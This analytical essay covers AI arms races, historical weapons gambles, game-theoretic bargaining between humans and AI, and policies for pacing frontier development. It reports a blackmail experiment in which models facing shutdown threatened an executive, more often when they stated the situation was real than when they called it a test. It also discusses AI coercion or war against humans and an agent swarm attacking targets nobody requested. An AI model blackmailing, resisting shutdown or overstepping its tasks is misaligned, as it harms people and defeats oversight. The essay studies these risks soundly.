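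The US practice of keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air is the best argument that AI is less novel than it seems. The United States exposed its own citizens, and Spain's, to a danger it couldn't measure because it feared falling behind an enemy. The gamble also helped produce the stability that Tan contrasts with the AI race, because bombers already in the air would survive a surprise attack and could retaliate. It wasn't the first such gamble, since the Manhattan Project's physicists had worried about igniting the atmosphere before anyone had a bomb.

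The comparison has limits. An accidental explosion could have destroyed a city, but it would have threatened civilization only if somebody had mistaken it for an attack. The Air Force also had a substitute for the airborne alert. When it ended the alert in 1968, after another crash scattered plutonium near Thule in Greenland, the United States already had missiles in silos and submarines to deter an attack. An AI company that wants to be first has no such substitute for developing its most capable systems.

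### A race against a rival that had stopped

The Soviet biological weapons program was a worse gamble, because its benefits were doubtful. In 1937 Abram Berlin, the deputy director of a military institute outside Moscow, unknowingly caught plague while working on a vaccine, then traveled into the city. He infected two other people, and all three died (Zilinskas 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). The government moved the institute to an island in a lake.

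In the early 1970s, smallpox virus drifted from an open-air test on an island in the Aral Sea to a research ship. An infected scientist carried it to the port of Aralsk, where it killed three to five people, depending on the account. In 1979, somebody removed a clogged exhaust filter at an anthrax plant in Sverdlovsk and nobody replaced it. Dhawan and colleagues report that the machines ran for several hours without it. Soviet figures recorded 66 deaths among 96 cases, but the true number is unknown because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. Workers had already complained about clogged filters and neglected maintenance. The authorities blamed contaminated meat and moved production to Kazakhstan.

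According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons program at the end of 1971, a few months before signing the treaty that banned such weapons. None of the scientists whom Zilinskas and co-author Milton Leitenberg interviewed had high enough clearance to know the war plans, but they had educated guesses about what the country stood to gain. Contagious germs might have killed Americans who survived a nuclear war, or other agents might have offset China's larger population.

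Leitenberg was less sure that there was a plan. Wellerstein (2012), in *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, summarizes a talk in which Leitenberg said the Soviet Union had no practical way to deliver the weapons to the United States. Work on a missile warhead had not succeeded, and the only suitable aircraft were too slow to survive NATO's defenses. The weapons were also no use for coercion, because the government denied having them. Biological weapons may not be much use as a deterrent even when a state admits to having them (War on the Rocks).

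Careers and budgets explain the expansion of the Soviet bioweapons program better than strategy does. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted to rebuild Soviet genetics after decades of state suppression. He supposedly said that nobody would fund ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing program, had to defend it against colleagues who thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Both men could gain from a larger program while the people of Sverdlovsk bore much of the danger. Models that treat a state as a single player can't represent a risk that some of its people create and others bear. A government's AI project could also create this kind of risk.

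Soviet officials also misjudged their rival. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in November 1969, and in August 1972 a Soviet delegation visited laboratories that the US government was converting to cancer research. Its leader complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told Soviet weapons scientists in mandatory briefings that the American program was continuing. The United States had encouraged this belief in the late 1960s by feeding the Soviet Union false reports through a double agent. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this deception "a horrendous mistake" in *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Federation of American Scientists summary of their book.

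In the notation above, $b$ was close to 1, but many of the people running the Soviet program acted as if it were 0. Some intelligence chiefs probably knew it wasn't. A government can therefore be sincere but wrong in assuming that its rival will go ahead, which is what the countries in Tan's AI race assume about each other. The rival may be unable to correct the mistake by allowing inspections. The same problem could arise with AI, because an inspector can't tell what the chips are computing by walking through a data center.

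Secrecy also makes the danger harder to estimate. Dhawan and colleagues list 70 reported laboratory leaks since 1901. But *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* finds only one well-documented accident in a state weapons program after 1975, the one in Sverdlovsk, and says there were almost certainly others.

### Private firms and early profits

Governments decided how many nuclear weapons to build and whether to keep them on alert, but companies make many of the equivalent decisions about AI. *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History* (2026), by the historian Niall Ferguson, describes two "barely controlled" races, one among about five American companies and the other between the United States and China. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would therefore have to restrain the companies too. Ferguson nevertheless thinks the remedy is the kind of strategic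 doctrine and arms control that stabilized the Cold War, whereas Tan thinks deterrence can't stabilize competition over AI.

AI also earns money long before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. In June 2026, Anthropic filed plans for a public share sale that could value the company at nearly $1 trillion. A nuclear arsenal costs the government money, so a finance minister has a reason to favor a treaty. But income from current AI helps pay for the development of future AI, and customers and shareholders who benefit from AI have a reason to oppose a halt.

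Early profits could also make a company more careful, because it has more to lose. By the break-even formula, a company worth $100 billion that stood to gain another $100 billion from its next system should accept up to a 50 percent risk of losing everything. If it were already worth $1 trillion, it should accept only about 9 percent. But this assumes the company would keep its value if it waited. If a rival's next system would take most of its customers, the trillion dollars is at risk either way, and much of the reason for caution disappears.

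How long a lead would last matters just as much. The American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, but the Lowy Institute article assumes that an AGI monopoly would be nearly permanent. If an AGI monopoly also lasted only a few years, AI would be much closer to the nuclear case, and a country could tolerate coming second.

### When the technology makes the threat

Unlike a nuclear weapon or any other earlier weapon, an AI system with its own goals could decide whom to threaten and what to demand. Even Kahn's doomsday machine would only have carried out a threat that people had chosen for it.

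In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein examines how such a conflict might turn violent, using a standard model in which two sides dispute resources worth 1. War destroys a share $d$ of the resources and gives the winner the rest. If each side has an even chance of winning and $d$ is 20 percent, each expects 0.4 from fighting, so both would prefer any split that gave each more than 0.4.

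This bargain can fail if the two sides disagree about who would win. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are each side's estimate of its own chance of victory, an acceptable split exists only when

$$(p_A+p_B)(1-d) \leq 1.$$

If war would destroy 20 percent of what the two sides are fighting over, a deal can satisfy both as long as their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to no more than 125 percent. People who were certain of victory would insist on at least 80 percent, leaving the AI at most 20 percent. An AI that gave itself a 30 percent chance of winning would expect 24 percent from fighting, so it would rather fight. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is unusually likely with AI because nobody has fought a war against AI before, scores on AI tests don't translate into a chance of victory, and many people may refuse to believe that an AI could be a serious opponent.

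A bargain can also fail because one side is getting stronger. Suppose an AI has a 20 percent chance of winning a war today and will have a 95 percent chance later. A war today would settle who controls the resources in both periods and destroy a fifth of them in each. If each period's resources are worth 1, people could expect 0.64 per period from fighting now, or 1.28 in total. If they keep the peace, the most they can get is everything today and 0.24 later, or 1.24, so they attack. If the AI's later chance were only 60 percent, they could count on at least 1.32 from peace and would have no reason to attack. Some obvious compromises would themselves shift power. For example, an AI that accepted an off-switch would be weaker in every later negotiation.

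A war with an AI might be hard to limit once it began. Human enemies have often spared each other's cities or stopped at a border because both sides recognized the same limits and had similar things to lose. An AI may have no civilians or territory, and its data centers may be inside human cities.

Goldstein's analysis covers only AI systems with conflicting goals, strategic reasoning and roughly human-level power, because a much weaker AI couldn't fight and a much stronger one would have little need to bargain. If AI went quickly from much weaker to much stronger, his model might apply only briefly. He gives good reasons to think that a war between humans and AI would be harder to avoid than a war between states, but he doesn't show how likely a conflict is to arise.

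An AI could also use threats without a war. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example in which Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. Bob's critical risk is 10 percent. If Alice always carries out her threat when he refuses, threatening him is profitable for her if the chance that he pays is more than one in three. In a second version, Bob has a button that would destroy $2,000 of Alice's money, and he is sure to press it if she presses hers. Her threat is then profitable only if the chance that he pays is more than 71 percent.

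Counterthreats like Bob's work only against someone with something to lose. An AI that owned nothing and had copies out of reach might be hard to threaten back. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems territory, to help keep a war limited, and property rights, to encourage trade. Either would also give them something to lose. An AI might also threaten thousands of people separately, who would each have little power to retaliate unless they could coordinate.

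The essay mentions a reason why an AI able to predict people perfectly might not always have the upper hand. If the AI can see that a person will never give in, it has no reason to threaten that person, whereas people who can't see inside the AI may not know whether its threats are serious. But this protects only those who really would refuse, and the AI could use the same ability to identify everyone who would give in.

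### Blackmail in laboratory tests

Language models have already produced blackmail on a much smaller scale. In June 2025, Anthropic published an experiment on 16 models from several developers. Each model controlled an email account at a fictional company, and the emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. In one version of the test, the rate of attempted blackmail was 96 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 80 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

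The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being replaced, so these rates don't indicate how often models would do this in ordinary use. The models may also have been playing the part that the story seemed to call for, but that doesn't fully explain the results. In another version, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real and 6.5 percent of those in which it stated that it was being tested.

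The AI's threat was blackmail in the sense used here, but the harm was one man's embarrassment, and he could have ignored the message and shut the AI down. Goldstein's model concerns an opponent that might win a war, and existential coercion requires the power to destroy the target. The experiment shows that an AI can find leverage over a person and use it without being told to. To coerce a government, it would also have to survive an attempt to switch it off and control something the government couldn't do without. The government would also have to believe the AI's assurances, which may be difficult because software can keep a hidden copy of any secret it promises to delete.

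## Which measures reduce the gambling without making coercion easier?

A measure can make an AI disaster less likely and still leave other countries worse off. In an earlier example, a country facing a rival's superintelligence project had an expected loss of 28. There was a 10 percent chance of loss of control, which would mean a loss of 100 for the country. If the project succeeded, there was a 50 percent chance of subjugation, which would mean a loss of 40.

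Now suppose a merger of all the rival's projects cuts the chance of losing control to 2 percent but raises the chance of subjugation to 80 percent, because nobody is left to check the winner. The country's expected loss rises to 33.4. A speed limit that improved safety as much without changing who was ahead would instead lower the loss to 21.6.

Each measure therefore needs two verdicts. These are rough judgments, and most of them depend on enforcement.

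| Measure | Incentive to gamble | Power to coerce |
|---|---|---|
| **Common speed limit** | Much lower, if it covers every serious competitor | About the same among those it covers; outsiders gain |
| **Restraint by one developer** | Slightly lower | Moves to less careful developers |
| **Audits without a speed limit** | About the same, though accidents may be rarer | The same or higher |
| **Openness about internal capabilities** | Lower | Lower, unless it provokes an attack on the leader |
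| **Full open publication** | Much lower in theory | Lower for the leader, higher for everyone else |
| **Liability** | Lower, if developers pay in advance | About the same |
| **Sharing the prize** | Lower | Lower only if the winner shares power as well as money |
| **Verified agreement between states** | Lower, until somebody is close to succeeding | Lower, if it also limits how states use AI |
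| **Single controlled project** | Much lower, if it has no outside rival | Much higher |

### A speed limit for everyone

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for his September call to slow down. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and a swarm of AI agents that OpenAI was testing had attacked targets nobody had asked it to attack, including Hugging Face, an online hub for AI development. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

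Amodei's plan has three steps. First, frontier companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, with help from their governments. Finally, those governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He doesn't want to halt training, but he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

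Gan's model most strongly supports the second step, since a common rule cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 6 percent. But that rule lengthened the takeoff period by more than four years. A version that could add at most 12 months left the risk at 47 percent, so if Gan's pessimistic assumptions are right, Amodei's extra year or two would leave much of the danger.

A limit that applies to every lab does little to help any of them coerce the others, because it slows them all without changing their order. But Gan notes that secretly speeding up would still improve a lab's odds of winning, and a cheater that got far enough ahead could gain the kind of power the limit was supposed to prevent.

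### When only one developer slows down

Gan also works out what happens if one of three labs slows down and the other two respond as they like. All three start with half their computing power in capability research and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

| Restrained lab's research share | Other labs' research share | Risk if one lab slows | Risk if all three slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.06%** | 35% | 57% | 6% |
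| **5%** | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| **10%** | 46% | 68% | 52% |

Even if one lab almost stops, this achieves only 27 percent of what the same limit would achieve if it covered all three. The other two slow down somewhat, because each is now more likely to win anyway and gains less from extra speed. But if the prize were worth less than three times what each lab keeps whether or not it wins, they would speed up in response to a small slowdown by the first lab. A voluntary pledge by all three wouldn't hold, since each would gain by breaking it.

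Restraint by one lab also gives the lead to less restrained competitors. If the careful lab was also the least likely to abuse its power, the risks of catastrophe and coercion could both grow.

Amodei calls his partial answer the "Race to the Top." He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

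The events of September fit both views. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman quickly said OpenAI would adopt them too. Altman was more hesitant about slowing down. Devor's *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat* reports that he had told employees OpenAI was open to it but that he worried competitors wouldn't coordinate. A good example seems to spread more easily when a company can follow it without losing its position.

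### Audits and the White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text, which commits each company to four layers of controls and audits:

- **Internal controls** that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment.
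- **An internal team** that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator** that makes its own assessment of the controls.
- **An independent committee of the board** that receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. For now, nobody can enforce the accord in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor and no single testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting without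 signing.

The accord contains no speed limit, and Gan concludes that it won't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up as before. Audits could still make the race safer by pushing labs to do more safety research, but the risk compensation described earlier would offset part of the gain. If every lab raised safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, racing labs would also raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to about 54 percent. If audits instead made each hour of safety research more productive, faster racing would cancel roughly a quarter to a third of the benefit.

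Audits would probably work better than the 54 percent figure suggests. A lab that uses 25 percent of its computing power for safety and 75 percent for capabilities has none left for customers. The lab loses nothing by this in Gan's model, because the model leaves out revenue during the race. A real company would have to keep serving customers, so it couldn't speed up by that much. Gan also doesn't try to measure how well audits catch dangerous models before release.

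Under the accord, companies promise that their models won't hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways," and auditors check whether the controls are "operating as intended." An AI that broke into a foreign power grid on its owner's orders would be working as intended. These audits could therefore make AI a more reliable weapon for coercion without restraining the people who control it. Auditors could also look for misuse, such as a system's hidden loyalty to one executive or official, but the accord doesn't ask them to.

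### What companies keep to themselves

Fudenberg and Koh also analyze the case in which each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay $L$, when the rival deploys its new model. Both firms pace, and each threatens to race forever if it sees that the other has cheated. A cheater can race unseen for a time $L$, and the lead it builds is permanent.

If the hazard is a constant $\lambda$ whenever the leader is ahead of safety research, cheating doesn't pay as long as

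$$\frac{1-e^{-kL}}{k}+\frac{e^{-kL}}{k+\beta(1-g)} \leq \frac{1}{r-g(\alpha-\beta)},$$

where $r$ is the discount rate and $k = r+\lambda-\alpha+\beta g$. The first term on the left is what the cheater earns before its rival's response reaches the market, and the second is what it earns afterward. The right-hand side is the value of pacing.

With the earlier values ($\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$, $g = 0.5$), a discount rate of 3 and a hazard of 0.9, pacing can survive a delay in which the cheater's profits rise to 84 percent above the pacing level. At a hazard of 0.6, that limit falls to 9 percent. Above a hazard of 1, pacing can survive any delay, because cheating is too dangerous even for the cheater. Secrecy therefore does the most damage when the danger is real but moderate, and firms that disagree about the danger may also disagree about how much secrecy is tolerable.

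This is a problem for the version of pacing that Musk seemed to have in mind. According to Outlook India, he thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would lengthen the delay before release without slowing research. It would also leave each company with a private system stronger than anything outsiders had for defense, which would make it easier to threaten them.

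Fudenberg and Koh point out that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay by following a company's internal research before anything is released. Amodei says Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November. In the model, the incentive to cheat depends on how soon the *rival* finds out, so a report that arrives late or leaves out the capabilities discourages cheating much less.

Openness also makes it harder to surprise everyone with a decisive advantage. But a foreign government could read the same reports and decide to attack while it still can. Evaluators could reduce this risk by reporting whether a company is keeping to an agreed pace, without publishing how its models work or where they run.

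### Publishing everything

Full publication has a much larger effect. If all three labs immediately released all their capability findings, they would work from the same body of knowledge. In Gan's model, this would slow them to the same pace as the common rule, with each using an average of 0.06 percent of its computing power for capability research.

Publication removes both causes of the race. No lab can get ahead, because its rivals learn everything it learns. Each lab also takes the whole hazard into account, because it faces the same trade-off between danger and delay as the industry does. When one of three labs does more research, the shared frontier moves a third as far as if all three had, which adds a third of the extra hazard and saves a third of the time.

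Gan lists three ways real publication would fall short. A lab that published late would get a head start, a lab could keep some research private, and foreign rivals could use whatever the others published. The model also includes no drawback to contributing beyond its effect on speed and danger. A company that spent billions on research would want a return, so governments would probably have to make publication compulsory and catch companies that held back their best ideas.

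The effect on coercion is more worrying. Publication weakens a would-be monopolist, but it also arms people who could never have built the technology themselves. Suppose each holder of a dangerous capability has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of using it to threaten others. With five holders, the chance that at least one does is about 0.5 percent. With a thousand, it is about 63 percent. Defenders would have the same knowledge, which helps a great deal against software attacks, where they can patch the flaws, but much less against a new pathogen. No one can withdraw a method once it is published. Publishing only safety findings avoids most of these problems, but it doesn't end the competition for strategic advantage.

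### Making the winner pay

Tan proposes to close the suicide region by changing the payoffs. In the earlier example, deployment costs 1 and carries a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe in which each country would lose 9. The two countries rush to deploy once AGI is worth 1.25, although deployment benefits them jointly only if it is worth at least 5.75.

Suppose a regulator makes the first to deploy put up a deposit $X$, which it loses in a catastrophe. The country that comes second owes nothing, so the deposit doesn't cancel out the way the shared loss did. The threshold for deployment becomes

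$$V_P = \frac{I+pX}{1-p}.$$

A deposit of 18, twice each country's loss, raises the threshold to 5.75. Tan calls this the double liability rule.

If a disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue or to pay. Tan therefore wants developers to hand over a deposit before deployment, and to forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. This is better than the rule in the formula, which takes the deposit only after a catastrophe. A certain loss of 3.6 deters as well as a one-in-five chance of losing 18, so the deposit can be much smaller. But Tan's rule relies on the certificate being right, and tests can't yet establish that a very capable system is safe.

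Tan admits that nobody could post a deposit of twice the cost of global ruin, and expects liability to work best for disasters that people would survive. Even a large deposit might look cheap to a developer that expected to dominate the world, and no regulator could collect one from the American or Chinese government. Liability also does nothing to prevent coercion, because an owner that deployed a certified system would get its deposit back even if it then used the system to subjugate its neighbors.

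The other remedy is to share the prize. If the loser receives a share $f$ of AGI's value, the threshold rises to the level that is best for both countries when

$$f = \frac{pL}{I+2pL}.$$

In the example, the loser needs about 39 percent. If the loss from a catastrophe is 99 instead of 9, it needs about 49 percent. So the worse the catastrophe, the closer the countries have to come to an even split. Tan suggests setting the share too high rather than too low, because waiting too long only postpones the benefits, whereas deploying too early could end in ruin. (Postponement isn't harmless, as Bostrom's argument about deaths from disease shows.)

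One way to share the gains is a "windfall clause," in which developers promise to give away part of any enormous profits. This reduces the fear of being poor more than the fear of being conquered. A rival that received 40 percent of the profits would still be at the mercy of a winner with an unbeatable army, which could stop paying at any time. Reducing coercion would require giving the loser something it could hold on to, such as its own copy of the system or a share in controlling it.

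### Would an agreement to slow down be legal?

Competitors who agree to hold back a product usually risk violating antitrust law. Amodei acknowledges that some of the coordination he wants is "legally challenging" and would need government support. Even a small risk of a lawsuit could discourage companies from discussing speed limits.

Gan favors treating agreements on safety and research speed differently from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless. Under existing Justice Department guidance, the government weighs the benefits and harms of certain joint ventures and standards instead of condemning them automatically. Gan notes that even the White House Accord may raise antitrust concerns, because its signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

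Some caution makes sense, because companies that can agree to slow down can also agree to exploit their customers or shut out newcomers. A law limiting how fast they could go would avoid much of this problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule and would have less reason to meet in private to negotiate one.

### Does pacing protect the companies that are ahead?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow everyone down. Other critics have warned that government intervention could mainly protect established firms' profits. In August, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller companies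 were already unhappy about being left out of a federal process in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia had met with the White House.

The strength of this objection depends on the measure. Audits, board committees and large deposits cost about the same for a small company as for a big one, so they favor companies that are already rich. A speed limit at the frontier favors the companies behind it, provided they can keep advancing. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, for example, the leader gives up its advantage by waiting while the follower catches up. Their model has only two firms and no newcomers, but a legislator could apply the same principle by limiting only the most capable systems. Karpf's suspicion would be justified if a rule instead froze every company at its current rank.

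Support for pacing also goes beyond chief executives. A statement urging the US government to back the development of tools for pacing had 1,386 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies. These employees also have shares and salaries at stake, but most would gain little from keeping out competitors that might want to hire them.

### Does pacing hand the lead to China?

Trump objected that whoever wins AI wins. Amodei had already argued that coordinated pacing could buy time without sacrificing the American lead. To keep that lead, he wants to block China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and to protect American models better against theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

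If Chinese developers are a year behind and export controls keep them there, American companies could slow down for a while and still be ahead. Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten Western dominance. That may be true of a slowdown lasting months, but it is much harder to believe of Gan's common rule, which adds more than four years, unless China joins in.

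The same reassurance makes China less likely to join. A plan that slows American AI while holding China back reduces China's risk from an American accident but does little to ease its fear of American domination. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, calling Amodei's proposal an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony." The newspaper has an interest in ending export controls, but its complaint matches the problem with assurances, because Washington would be asking for cooperation while keeping the power that Beijing fears.

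The United States could offer to let its lead shrink in exchange for inspections and a limit on how fast China develops AI. This would reduce its power to coerce China, but a closer race gives both sides more reason to cut corners on safety if the agreement fails. Tan expects verification to help most in the early years, while the rival is still far from deploying AGI. Near the end, a lagging country might learn from inspections that it is about to lose and deploy an unsafe system in desperation. Tan would therefore combine verification with sharing the benefits of AGI, so that coming second is bearable.

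Amodei credits the White House with moving to set up an incident-reporting hotline with China, which is a less ambitious measure. A hotline could help each government learn that the other is frightened, which matters a lot in a stag hunt. But reporting accidents doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, or what a government may do with an AI that obeys it.

### One project instead of many

A single project would end the race most directly. In Gan's formula, a lab with no competitors cannot gain by taking the prize from a rival, and it takes into account all the hazard it creates. It therefore moves at the same pace as labs under the common rule, and the chance of catastrophe again falls to about 6 percent.

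This holds only if the project has no serious rival. An American project that absorbed every American lab would still be racing China, possibly with more resources and more government secrecy than before. A project with no rival would give its leaders power that makes a coup easier, as Davidson and colleagues warned. Combining the labs into one project therefore does as much as any measure to stop the gambling, but it is also the worst measure for coercion.

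Several governments could run the project jointly, so that none could deploy the system or give it orders alone. Any of them could block a reckless launch or an attack on the others. But each could also withhold its consent until the others met its demands, and those demands could be large if people were dying of diseases the system could cure.
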